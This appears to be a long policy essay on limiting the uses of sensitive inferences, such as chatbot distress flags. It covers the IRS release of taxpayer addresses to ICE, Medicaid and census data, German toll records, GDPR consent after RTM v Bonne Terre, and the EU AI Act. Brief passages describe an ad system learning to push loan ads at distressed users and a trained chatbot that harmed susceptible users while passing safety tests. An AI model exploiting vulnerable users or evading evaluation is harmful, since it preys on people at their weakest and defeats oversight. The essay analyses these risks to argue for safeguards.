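Letting an ad system read a user's distress score is dangerous even if nobody plans to exploit it. OpenAI selects ads partly by their expected outcomes, and advertisers can ask it to optimise for results such as sales. If a system trained on sales could also read the score, it might learn that people just below the threshold for blocking ads are unusually likely to take out a loan. It could then show them more loan ads without any engineer having chosen that policy.

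A plain "no" reveals much less if the gate returns the same answer for unrelated reasons. OpenAI also withholds ads from Plus and Pro accounts, temporary chats and conversations about politics. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations involve a user in distress, and the gate blocks those 20 and, for other reasons, 30% of the remaining 980, which is 294. Only 20 of the 314 refusals, or about 6%, then concern distress. If the gate attached a reason to each refusal, anyone with access to the log could immediately pick out those 20, along with any users the classifier had wrongly flagged.

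This protection weakens as refusals accumulate. An account that receives only refusals for months may well belong to a teenager, and a sudden run of refusals may indicate that the user's marriage has just ended. The advertising system should therefore not keep a history of refusals for each account.

The gate also does little if the advertising system can read the conversation itself. OpenAI's system uses the context and intent of the current chat, which could be enough to infer distress again. A stricter version would give the advertising system just a short topic label, such as "mattresses", and only after the gate had approved an ad.

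Advertisers can also learn about users without seeing their chats. They supply "context hints" describing the conversations in which their products may be relevant, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT the basics*. If an approved seller of sleep-apnoea tests advertises only with hints about snoring, it can guess what a visitor who clicks was discussing. OpenAI's terms forbid advertisers to infer sensitive information in this way, but a yes-or-no gate cannot prevent it. Broader hints would reveal less but make the ads less relevant.

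OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that it checks placement as a final step. Separate systems can still exchange a detailed score, so these statements don't show how much user information the advertising system receives. To determine that, an auditor would need a list of every field about a user that reaches the advertising system, including the fields used to train it.

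## Statutes that list the permitted uses

Statutes are harder to change than OpenAI's advertising rules, which the company can loosen by adding an entry to a changelog. The strictest statutes list the permitted uses and prohibit all others.

The United States has had a closed list of permitted uses for tax records since 1976. Before that, they were public records, and the executive branch controlled access to them, according to *CTR v IRS Opinion* (2025). Congress changed this after Watergate, during which the White House had tried to harass people on its "enemies list". Section 6103 of the tax code now makes almost everything the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) holds about a taxpayer confidential, "except as authorized by this title".

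The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information* contains about 25 pages of exceptions. They allow the IRS to disclose addresses to help find people who have defaulted on student loans, workers exposed to hazards on the job, and blood donors who may carry HIV. Even a list this long is closed, because Congress has to write each new use into it.

### Features of a strong list

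Five features make a list of permitted uses harder to evade. COVIDSafe's statute had most of them, and the tax code spreads them over several sections. House Committee on Ways and Means (1997) described the criminal penalty, and the right to sue is in the U.S. Code's *Civil damages for unauthorized inspection or disclosure of returns and return information* (2011).

| Feature | What it guards against | Tax records |
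| --- | --- | --- |
| Bar on other legal powers | Police or agencies using a general power to get round the list | Only the tax code can authorise a disclosure |
| Criminal penalties | Officials treating the list as advice | Up to five years in prison for wilful disclosure |
| Right to sue | Leaving enforcement to the government that broke the rule | At least $1,000 per unlawful disclosure |
| Outside inspection | Misuse that nobody notices | A log that a congressional committee can examine, and a yearly public count for each agency |
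| Deletion date | New uses for old data | None for criminal investigators, who may keep the data if they keep it secure |

On paper, only the last of these is missing. In 2025 the government tested the others.

### How the IRS released 47,289 addresses

In February 2025, immigration officials asked the IRS for a wide range of taxpayer data, according to a Politico report quoted in TaxProf Blog's *ICE and the IRS Updates After Court Filings* (2025). Many immigrants without legal status file tax returns, so the IRS often has their addresses. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, wanted those addresses.

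The IRS had long refused such requests. Its manual stated that "Requests for addresses only are invalid", and in 2017 it told a reporter that it had no authority to share tax data with ICE. But on 7 April 2025 it agreed to give ICE the addresses of people under criminal investigation for staying in the country after a final removal order. The acting IRS commissioner, Melanie Krause, resigned in protest, according to *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (Bramwell, 2026).

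The agreement relied on an existing exception for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. To use it, the head of an agency must make a written request that gives the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the criminal law involved and the reason the information matters. The IRS may give the information only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case, who may use it solely for that case. No judge has to approve the request. (It seems odd to require an address from someone who is asking for one, but the investigator may have an old address and want the current one.)

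These conditions suit a detective investigating one person, but ICE sent a file covering about 1.28 million people. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes how the IRS handled it. If ICE had supplied a social security number, the IRS compared the name and number with its own records and, when they matched, returned the person's last known address. The IRS checked the address field in ICE's file only for a five- or nine-digit number, the length of an American postal code, and some of the addresses in the file read "Unknown Address".

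The IRS released 47,289 addresses this way and by a second matching method, about 3.7% of the number requested, all to a single ICE employee. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026) reported that the government's lawyers acknowledged at a court hearing that sharing on this scale had no precedent.

In November 2025, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, a federal judge in Washington, suspended the procedure. The following February she found that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", according to *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE ‘approximately 42,695 times.’* (Hussein, 2026). That is the number of addresses released after a match on name and number alone. Few of these releases appear to have involved a missing address, since the IRS estimated that ICE's address was potentially incomplete or insufficient for fewer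 than 5% of the 47,289 people, or at most about 2,360. But the address requirement exists to make sure that an agency has already identified the person it is looking for, which the IRS cannot confirm without reading the address ICE supplied.

### Why two appeal panels disagreed

On 24 February 2026, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the agreement between the IRS and ICE. On 8 September, another panel of the same court upheld Kollar-Kotelly's injunction. Judge Patricia Millett joined both rulings, which are compatible because the two groups of plaintiffs had challenged different things.

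The immigrant organisations in the February case challenged the agreement as written, arguing that the exception did not allow the IRS to release only an address. Edwards (2026) rejected this argument for the court in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*. The exception does not cover information that taxpayers supplied about themselves, but under one clause, a taxpayer's identity, including the mailing address, does not count as such information. The agreement also repeated the statute's conditions, so it was lawful as written. The panel knew by then that the IRS had not followed those conditions, but ruled that this was not part of the case.

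The September case was about what the IRS had done with ICE's file. The panel found that the procedure probably broke the law in at least two ways, because it did not require ICE to supply an address and did not restrict the data to people working on each case. The government had argued that an official could be personally and directly engaged in an investigation that began with a "high-level view" of agency data. Public Citizen, whose lawyers brought the February case, says the procedure also did not require ICE to explain why each address was relevant.

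Together, the rulings let ICE get addresses from the IRS, but only for people it has individually identified and is investigating for a crime. Both rulings are preliminary because neither court has held a full trial.

The old protection against address-only requests therefore disappeared without a vote in Congress. It had existed only in non-binding sources, such as the IRS manual and a 1982 congressional committee report, which stated that identity information should be protected unless an agency was also asking for something else. Edwards held that this statement of intent could not override the text. If Congress had copied a sentence from the manual into the statute, that would probably have stopped the whole programme.

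Congress had also misjudged which data would be dangerous. It protected names and addresses less than income, which most people would consider more private. But the address is the most dangerous item on the form for someone whom ICE wants to arrest. A limit on AI safety flags could repeat this mistake if it protected the text of a conversation about suicide but treated the user's email address or location as routine.

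### Did the other safeguards work?

The conditions in the exception stopped the transfers, but only after people sued. The public count of disclosures would have taken longer, because the IRS has 90 days after each year ends to produce it. The count covering addresses released in August 2025 was therefore not due until late March 2026. Newspapers had reported ICE's plans before the agreement existed, and the lawsuits then revealed the figures.

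The courts also depended on the IRS to admit its errors. Its chief risk officer said the agency had learned of the incomplete addresses in late January 2026, but it did not tell the courts until 11 February. Kollar-Kotelly wrote that the delay could be a sign of "bad faith", according to The Washington Times (2026).

The penalties have had less effect so far. At $1,000 for each disclosure, 42,695 violations would cost the government about $42.7 million if everyone affected sued and won. But the law excuses a disclosure that results from "a good faith, but erroneous, interpretation" of section 6103, and the IRS can use that defence. It will be harder to do so next time, because the September panel warned that the IRS was "now on notice twice over" and that wilful disclosure carried "steep civil and criminal consequences", as quoted in FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing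 taxpayer data with ICE* (2026). People also have to know about a disclosure to sue over it, and under the 2011 text, the government had to notify them only if it brought criminal charges against someone.

The missing deletion date also matters because ICE already had the addresses when the court stepped in. ICE agreed to set them aside temporarily. In a separate case, *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent*, Talwani (2026) considered organisations that help immigrants with their taxes. They could not lawfully tell members not to file, but could hardly encourage them to file if that meant giving ICE their addresses. Talwani barred ICE and its parent department from viewing, copying or acting on the data.

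The government has appealed, arguing that the law permits the disclosures and that the organisations have no right to sue (Shaw, 2026, *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*). At the hearing in October 2026, the appeal judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading could expose nearly anyone's tax returns (Law360, *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). If the government wins anyway, ICE could start using addresses that a deletion rule might have removed.

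### Medicaid: a limit that rested on policy

For the same reason, ICE wanted addresses held by Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. The states run Medicaid and send their records to a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). The records cover some immigrants without legal status, because Medicaid can pay for their emergency care.

Federal law restricts what states may do with Medicaid records but, unlike the tax code, does not bar the use of other laws to obtain them. A 1952 immigration statute directs federal agencies to give immigration authorities, on request, information about the identity and location of noncitizens. Medicaid data was kept from ICE largely by policy. CMS had used the records to run its own programmes, and ICE had promised in a 2013 memo not to use information from health coverage applications to pursue immigrants.

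In June 2025, CMS gave several states' Medicaid data to the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. A group of states sued, and on 12 August Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco barred the department from using those states' data for immigration enforcement. He found that the agencies had dropped a long-standing policy without giving proper reasons. He did not find that the law prohibited the sharing, and the injunction would last only until the agencies gave proper reasons for the change.

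The agencies then rescinded the old policy and published their reasons for a new one. On 29 December, Chhabria allowed them to share basic details such as addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and immigration status. They still could not share health information or the records of citizens and permanent residents. The two sides were still disputing enforcement in 2026.

The policy protected patients in those states for about four and a half months. That protection came from the change-in-position doctrine, a rule in American law that an agency reversing itself must acknowledge the change and justify it. The doctrine did not help the tax plaintiffs in February, because a 2024 Supreme Court decision requires judges to determine the best reading of a statute themselves, regardless of the agency's earlier view. Some lawyers thought the February ruling threatened the doctrine itself, but Yale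 Journal on Regulation's *The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores (D.C. Cir.)* argues that it survives.

ICE thus gained access to addresses in both cases, but on different terms. For tax records, it must make a separate case for each person. For Medicaid, the agencies could share basic details in bulk once they had explained their reasons. The terms differ because Congress wrote conditions into the tax code that no agency can rescind.

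### The census in wartime

Census answers had legal protection in the United States well before tax records did. A 1929 law allowed the Census Bureau to use census answers only for statistics. In his proclamation for the 1940 census, President Roosevelt told people they need not fear disclosure of anything about them as individuals.

In March 1942, Congress passed the Second War Powers Act. One section let the government share census information with any federal agency for use in the war. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson later found records showing that in August 1943, the Census Bureau gave the Treasury, which then ran the Secret Service, the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

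The better-known use of the census against Japanese Americans did not require the new law. The bureau helped the army remove them from the West Coast by supplying counts of how many lived in small areas, down to city blocks. These tables contained no names, so the ban on identifying individuals did not cover them. A limit on AI inferences could have a similar gap. A rule that protects each user's distress flag might still let a company sell a map of the neighbourhoods where distress is most common.

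The wartime power lapsed in 1947, and Congress later made the protection stronger than before. In 1961, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could demand the copies of census forms that companies kept in their files. Congress responded the next year by making those copies immune from legal process.

### German toll data

Germany has charged heavy trucks for using its motorways since 2005. The system records where each truck has driven, and cameras above the road photograph passing vehicles to catch drivers who haven't paid. Detectives would find these records useful.

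The toll statute originally limited the data to toll purposes without mentioning the police. In 2003, before toll collection began, a local court in Gummersbach ruled that investigators could have the data. Parliament amended the statute in late 2004 to state that nobody may transfer, use or seize the data under any other law. The amendment left much less room for interpretation than the ban on using Luca's contact data, which prosecutors in Mainz and Koblenz weighed against the seriousness of each crime.

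Several politicians and police chiefs have since tried to change the toll law. Wolfgang Schäuble, then interior minister, called for access to toll data in serious cases soon after tolling began. In 2013, the head of the federal criminal police wanted the data while police were hunting a truck driver who had fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles on the motorways. Hans-Peter Friedrich, the interior minister at the time, proposed allowing access during that year's coalition talks but withdrew the idea after protests. The police had already caught the gunman by setting up their own number-plate readers.

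The ban can hinder criminal investigations. After a woman was murdered while jogging near Endingen in 2016, toll records from Austria, where police could use them, helped investigators identify the killer, a truck driver. The ban would have kept them from using German toll records.

The ban was still in force in 2025, 20 years after the toll began. It has come closer to holding than any other limit on police use described so far. Police and ministers openly wanted the data, and the federal data protection commissioner can inspect the system, yet no police use since the 2004 amendment has become widely known. A published audit of who has opened the records would strengthen the evidence. The law also requires the operators to immediately delete photographs of vehicles that owe no toll, which leaves less data for anyone to request.

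### What it costs to repeal a limit

A legislature can repeal any of these laws, but a closed list still seems safer than a company's promise because repeal takes a bill and a vote, and people can usually find out about it before it takes effect. Singapore's Parliament, for instance, debated the TraceTogether exceptions in public. People who object to a repeal can also stop handing over new data.

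Reinterpreting a statute is much easier than amending it. The IRS and ICE needed only an agreement between two departments, and the IRS had released tens of thousands of addresses within about four months of signing it. The government could have asked Congress to amend section 6103 to allow bulk requests. When it complained in court that the law was hampering criminal investigations, the September panel replied that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court", according to Law & Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns* (2026).

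Germany's toll law suggests that it matters how hard a purpose limit is to loosen. Under its 2004 wording, anyone who wanted police access had to propose it openly, and those proposals failed. Truck tolls may be an easy case, though, because the photographs include ordinary drivers, so many voters could imagine themselves in the database.

The wartime census shows how easy it can become to repeal a purpose limit openly. Congress acted during an emergency, in a long bill about many other things, and the people harmed belonged to a small minority with few defenders. Users whom an AI system has flagged as suicidal or dangerous might also have few defenders.

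Deleting data gives some protection against later changes to the law. Congress could permit new uses of the 1940 census answers in 1942 because the Census Bureau still had them. A later legislature could do the same with an age estimate that a company keeps for the life of an account, but not with a distress flag that the company deleted when the conversation ended.

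## Data protection law and the consent of vulnerable people

American tax returns are covered by a specific statute, but a chatbot's record that a user seemed distressed usually isn't. In Europe that record falls under the GDPR, so a company that wants to use it for a new purpose has to assess whether that purpose is compatible with the original one.

### The compatibility test

Suppose a chatbot flags users who seem distressed so that it can answer them more gently and suggest a helpline. Later the company wants to use the same flag in deciding which offers each user sees first. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for judging whether the new use is compatible with the original purpose.

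| Factor | A distress flag used to rank offers |
| --- | --- |
| The link between the two purposes | Weak. The safety team wants to relieve the user's distress, while the sales team may profit from it. |
| The context, especially the user's relationship with the company | Users confided in a chatbot, and the company told them the flag was for their safety. They would not expect it to affect offers. |
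| The nature of the data, especially whether it is sensitive | Signs of depression or self-harm concern health, which gets extra protection. |
| The possible consequences for the user | Someone may borrow or buy when their judgement is at its worst. |
| Safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes | Useful against leaks, but the ranking works only if the system can connect the flag to the right user. |

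A regulator would probably not find this case hard. But the company makes the first assessment itself, and the GDPR doesn't specify how to weigh the factors. If the company had originally described its purpose as "responding to your needs", it could argue that a well-chosen loan offer serves that purpose.

The EU's Court of Justice made the test somewhat firmer in *Digi* (2022), a case about a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customer records into a test database after a technical fault. The court required a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the original purpose and the new one. It accepted that testing and fixing errors could meet this standard, but did not allow a company to keep the copy for longer than that work required. On that reasoning, a company could probably use old distress flags to repair a faulty distress classifier, but not to rank offers.

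Reuse for research or statistics counts as compatible without the comparison if the company has suitable safeguards. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a list of purposes that are automatically compatible. These include detecting crime and safeguarding vulnerable people, so a British company could more easily justify giving a distress flag to the police than to a lender.

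### When a guess counts as sensitive data

The GDPR forbids the use of sensitive data unless one of a limited set of exceptions applies. The sensitive categories include health, sexual orientation, religion, political opinions and ethnic origin. In three rulings, the Court of Justice extended these categories to information that people had not stated directly.

The 2022 ruling concerned a Lithuanian law that required some officials to publish a declaration naming their partner. The name is not sensitive in itself, but the court treated it as sensitive data because readers can deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it ruled that data about visits to certain websites could be sensitive whether or not the conclusion drawn from the data was correct, and whether or not the company was trying to draw it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated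 orders for non-prescription medicines as health data even though the customer might have been buying them for someone else.

These rulings protect people whom a classifier has flagged by mistake. In the earlier example, three in four distress flags were wrong. The *Meta* ruling makes it difficult for a company to argue that such flags reveal nothing about anyone's health.

The GDPR's special categories of personal data do not include age, debt or persuadability, and they cover loneliness only if it reveals something about the person's health. An inference that a user yields easily to pressure therefore gets only the GDPR's ordinary protection, although a seller might value it more than a diagnosis.

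### Consent as a way round the test

The compatibility test applies only when neither the user's consent nor a law permits the new use. A company whose new use would fail the test can therefore ask users to consent to it. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company has to prove that it was. For sensitive data it must also be explicit.

In *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd*, Lord Justice Warby (2026) describes two cases that show how demanding these conditions can be. The online lottery Planet49 used a pre-ticked box to get consent for tracking cookies, and the Court of Justice ruled that leaving the tick in place was not consent. The campaign group Leave.EU asked newsletter subscribers to accept information it thought might interest them, then sent them advertising for insurance. A British tribunal found that subscribers had agreed only to a newsletter about Brexit.

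To rank offers by a user's distress, a company would need a consent box with wording such as "use signs that I am distressed to choose offers for me". Most people would surely refuse, but someone in distress may click on whatever gets them back to the conversation fastest. *RTM* concerned whether such a click counts as consent.

### RTM v Bonne Terre

RTM, as the courts called him, was a compulsive gambler who had recovered by early 2019. In the two years before that, he gambled with Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG), which profiled him mainly from his betting and sent him targeted marketing. UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) reports his claim that SBG sent him an average of two marketing emails a day.

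SBG's records showed that RTM chose "accept and close" on a cookie banner in April 2017. That July, he apparently opted in to marketing, which began two days later. When SBG asked customers to renew their consent in April 2018, its records showed him ticking every box and keeping his existing preferences. He couldn't remember any of this. He said he had not read the privacy notice and would have ticked the boxes to make it go away.

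RTM sued for compensation, arguing that he had never agreed to the marketing and that SBG's processing of his data was unfair. In January 2025 Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled for him in the High Court, but on a ground he had not argued. She accepted that he had clicked to accept, had the legal capacity to consent and wanted the marketing, perhaps craved it. But she found that his compulsion had damaged his ability to choose, so his consent was "insufficiently freely given". She called it a fine balance and confined her decision to the facts and period in question.

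The ruling left gambling companies with a problem they could not fully solve, because a few customers would compulsively tick even the most carefully designed consent form, and the companies might be unable to tell which ones. *"Consent" must be assessed objectively, says Court of Appeal* (Information Rights and Wrongs, 2026) describes this as a risk of claims that businesses could not reasonably have defended.

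The Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the decision on 21 April 2026. Warby, who gave the main judgment, held that consent is an outward act, such as ticking a box. A court must decide whether that act was free, specific, informed and unambiguous by looking at what the company told the customer and at the general relationship between them. It should not investigate the customer's state of mind. An imbalance of power can invalidate consent only if it is built into the relationship, such as that between an employer and its staff. One customer's addiction does not create such an imbalance.

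Warby relied partly on the GDPR's wording, which defines consent as an "indication" of a person's wishes, and partly on practicality. He reasoned that if a customer's hidden addiction could invalidate consent, so could hidden blackmail, and no company could be sure of obeying the law. The court also found the trial unfair to SBG because the company had not had a proper chance to answer the judge's reasoning. It set aside the finding against SBG and said the case had to return to the High Court.

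The workability argument is strong against Collins Rice's version of the test but weaker against a compromise proposed by SBG itself and by the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. Under the compromise, a customer's vulnerability would count if the company knew or ought to have known about it. RTM's lawyers did not adopt this argument, and Warby rejected it, partly because a court would have to examine both the customer's condition and the company's knowledge of it, and the company might have to prove that it had not known.

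If a company has stored a flag recording that a user seems distressed, a court can more easily establish what the company knew, because it can read the company's database. Under this judgment, however, the flag would not affect whether the user's click counted as consent, provided the form was clear and offered a real choice.

### Fairness and what the company knew

Companies must also process data fairly, even when they have consent. Warby suggested that marketing to a person might be unfair if the company "knew or should have known" that something was overriding the person's will. He also said that a customer who tells the company about such a problem might not be giving "unambiguous" consent. The court did not need either remark to decide the appeal, so they do not bind later courts.

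Commentators differ on how much this helps vulnerable people. The law firm Lewis Silkin sees a possible new basis for claims and advises companies to record what they do when they notice signs of vulnerability. UK Human Rights Blog's *Cookies* (2026) predicts that claimants will have to show an objective fault in how the company obtained consent. SCL's *Court of Appeal clarifies consent standard in gambling advertising case* (2026) points instead to consumer protection and gambling regulation as separate sources of protection.

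Lewis Silkin's reading seems the most useful for AI systems. SBG had accepted at trial that a gambling company could not rely on "legitimate interests", the main alternative to consent, to market to someone it had grounds to know was a problem gambler. A chatbot company that had flagged a user as distressed would find it awkward to argue the opposite, although one company's concession is not a ruling. Users also tell chatbots about their problems far more readily than gamblers tell bookmakers. A court would still have to decide whether telling the chatbot counts as telling the company.

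If fairness depends on knowledge, a company might prefer not to look for distress. The words "should have known" are meant to prevent that, but their protection depends on what courts expect companies to notice. In November 2026, the High Court dismissed a negligence claim against Betfair by the widow of Luke Ashton, a gambler who had killed himself, and refused to turn the gambling regulator's code into a duty of care (Tupikova, 2026, *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair*). A lawyer whose firm represented SBG in the *RTM* appeal said the judgment narrows the circumstances in which an operator can be held to have known about a disorder (quoted in Evans, 2026, *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators*). *Ashton* is a negligence case, so it does not decide the fairness point, but a court considering fairness would face a similar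 question about knowledge.

The fairness argument also affects how to write a purpose limit. A rule that bars the marketing team from using distress flags would prevent the company from choosing offers based on users' distress, but it would also prevent the company from using the flags to exclude distressed users from marketing. The limit should allow the company to use a flag to withhold an offer but not to select one.

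The objective test still catches many bad practices. In 2024 the Information Commissioner reprimanded SBG for placing advertising cookies before visitors had consented, and Swansea University's *Nine in 10 UK gambling websites breaching data privacy law, study finds* (2026) reports that 86% of UK-licensed gambling sites breach the GDPR. Regulators can find a cookie that loads too early without knowing anything about the visitor.

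The law may change again. On 28 September 2026 the Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal in part (UK Supreme Court, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)*, 2026). One of the three issues he had raised was whether consent has a subjective side. His claims about fairness and purpose limitation also remain undecided, as does his argument that SBG's data was sensitive because it revealed an addiction. Courts in the EU do not have to follow the British rulings, although they apply nearly the same text.

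### Bans that consent does not lift

Some European rules avoid this dispute because they apply even if the user consents. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data. It also bans them from showing any advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. Neither ban requires investigators to prove that an advertisement harmed anyone.

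These bans cover only advertising, so a platform may still infer that a user is depressed and use the inference to rank videos, subject to the GDPR. They also apply only to platforms that publish what users post, and a chatbot does not publish its private conversations. A company that runs both a social network and a chatbot would face the bans on the first and perhaps not on the second. Under the Act, the rule on minors does not oblige platforms to collect more data to find out who is under age. This avoids forcing every platform to estimate ages, but it also gives platforms a reason not to find out which users are minors.

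The EU's AI Act goes beyond advertising. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) has banned AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A breach has four elements:

- Someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system. This can be its developer or a business that deploys it.
- The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
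- Its aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially.
- This causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The third element does not require intent, so it could cover a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to harm susceptible users without being told to.

The second and fourth elements narrow the ban considerably. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept that heavy debt can be a "specific social or economic situation" but exclude loneliness, because anyone can experience it. Distress would count only if it came with a disability, such as a lasting mental illness, or with another listed vulnerability. (A separate ban on manipulative techniques may protect lonely users, but it also requires significant harm.)

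The harm requirement could be hard to meet. DeepAI, for example, advertised a $39.99 meditation course to a reporter posing as a depressed 12-year-old boy. A real 12-year-old boy's age would satisfy the second element. Losing the money would hardly be significant harm, but giving up treatment because of the course might be, and investigators would have to show that he was reasonably likely to do so.

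Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act leaves a company free to estimate vulnerability, and even to use the estimate to sell things, until the effect becomes serious. Other parts of the Act ban the inference itself. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, whatever they plan to do with the result, so an investigator needs only to find the emotion detector. But the Commission's guidelines do not extend this ban to emotions inferred from written text, which is mostly what a chatbot has. Employers and schools may also still use emotion detectors for medical or safety reasons.

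### Changes in Brussels and in American states

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that would amend the GDPR. The proposal would make it easier to rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI, and would allow some sensitive data to remain in AI systems after a company has tried to remove it. Data would also stop counting as personal for a holder that has no realistic means of identifying the person. A company that received distress flags labelled only with codes might then fall outside the GDPR.

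A leaked draft had gone further and narrowed the definition of sensitive data to data that directly reveals a trait. This would have undone much of the effect of the three Court of Justice rulings and left many distress flags with only ordinary protection. The Commission dropped the narrower definition from the published proposal. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can both amend the proposal, and it has no effect until they agree on a text. Anyone writing a limit in December 2026 should therefore rely on the existing GDPR.

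The planned Digital Fairness Act is at an earlier stage. The Commission wants it to address addictive design, manipulative interfaces and personalisation that exploits consumers' weaknesses. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026, and even a proposal published on time would probably take years to become binding.

American states have moved faster, but most of the early chatbot laws concern what a chatbot must do for a user in crisis. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to refer them to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made, without identifying anyone. New York similarly requires operators to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. Both laws require an inference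 meant to protect the user, but neither law itself limits the other purposes for which the company may use it.

Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, limits how suppliers of mental health chatbots may use what users type. They may not use it to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. With limited exceptions, they also may not sell users' messages to third parties or share them. A rule for distress flags could reuse most of this wording. However, the law covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy, or that a reasonable person would think did, so it probably doesn't cover a general assistant, even if people regularly confide in it.

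California has also limited the use of age data. Under AB 1043, signed in October 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, operating systems will send apps a signal showing the user's age bracket. App developers must use the signal to comply with the law and may not share it with third parties for purposes the act does not require.

### Should the law regulate inferences or harm?

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that data protection law gives people rights over the data they hand over but little say over the conclusions drawn from it. They would require companies to justify high-risk inferences in advance by showing that the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant to a stated purpose, and that the method is accurate and statistically reliable. The person concerned could then challenge the inference.

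Daniel Solove (2024) takes nearly the opposite view in *Data Is What Data Does*. He argues that because algorithms can infer sensitive traits from almost any data, a law that protects sensitive data must either cover nearly all data or draw arbitrary lines. He also argues that the kind of data reveals little about the danger. Solove would base legal protection on how someone uses data and the harm or risk that results.

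Cases already described support both sides. Solove's point about arbitrary lines fits the American tax code, which protects addresses less than income. Staab and colleagues inferred a person's city from a remark about a road junction, and no list of sensitive data would include road junctions. But passing on distress flags that are mostly wrong would fail Wachter and Mittelstadt's demand for reliability even before anyone was hurt, while a rule about harm might not apply until someone was.

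Each proposal also has a practical weakness. Requiring a justification in advance works only if somebody decides to make the inference, but a language model estimates a user's education or class while writing a reply. To enforce a rule about harm, someone must be able to detect the harm and trace it to the system, and standard safety tests missed it in the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained.

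The two positions are closer on distress flags than they look. Wachter and Mittelstadt tie each inference to a purpose, so a company that had justified a flag for offering helplines would need a new justification to rank offers by it. Solove would object to the ranking because it might harm the user. They differ mainly over whether the company must first defend its inference or the authorities must first show a harm or a risk.

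The Digital Services Act and Utah's law suggest a workable middle course, which is to forbid specific uses without requiring proof of harm. This suits inferences about vulnerability, because a chatbot needs some of them to protect people. Persuadability scores have few protective uses, so the law could forbid companies to produce them at all. An investigator who found one would then not have to prove what it was for.

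## Limits built into systems, and what survives deletion

A law against persuadability scores works only if somebody enforces it. Engineers can also design the system so that the forbidden use is difficult or impossible. These designs differ in how much information they leave for a determined employee with broad access to find, or for a judge to order the company to hand over.

### Five designs for a distress estimate

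The table starts with the design that leaves the least behind.

| Design | What an insider could still get | What a court could still get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never make the estimate | Saved conversations, from which to make it later | The same conversations |
| Make it on the user's device | Whatever the device sends back | The same, or the device itself |
| Use it and discard it | Future estimates, by adding code that saves them | Future estimates, by ordering the company to keep them |
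| Store it under purpose tags | Stored estimates, after changing or evading a tag | All stored estimates |
| Store it under access rules alone | Stored estimates, with an ordinary login | All stored estimates |

The ranking assumes that the systems are otherwise equal. If a company never estimates distress but keeps every chat for years, anyone holding the chats can run a classifier over them later and make the estimate. A company that estimates distress in passing but deletes the chats the same day may leave less behind. A drafter therefore has to limit the storage of conversations as well as the inference.

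With an on-device design, the phone runs the classifier and the company's servers never receive the input. Apple's Communication Safety feature, for example, checks photos in a child's messages for nudity and blurs them, and Apple learns neither what the photo was nor what the check found. Exposure notification also did its matching on phones. But this design doesn't protect users if the phone reports the result, and a software update could add reporting to a check that had been private. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos bound for its cloud storage with a database of known child abuse images, and that Apple would be alerted to an account after about 30 matches. Critics feared that governments would demand matching against other databases, and Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

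On-device checks also do little for a chatbot that runs in a data centre, because the conversation reaches the company anyway. The best available design there is usually for the server to calculate a score, use it to choose a gentler reply or withhold an advertisement, and then clear it from memory. The estimate can still leave traces. If the chatbot offers a helpline number and the company saves the chat, the saved reply preserves the estimate almost as well as a database field would.

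Access rules list who may open a dataset but don't restrict what those people do next, so an engineer who may open distress flags to repair the classifier can also copy them into a table for the advertising team. Purpose tags are meant to prevent that copy. They don't stop a judge from demanding the estimates, but they help against insiders and accidents. In one such accident, Twitter apparently let advertisers use security phone numbers for five years without noticing.

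### How purpose tags work

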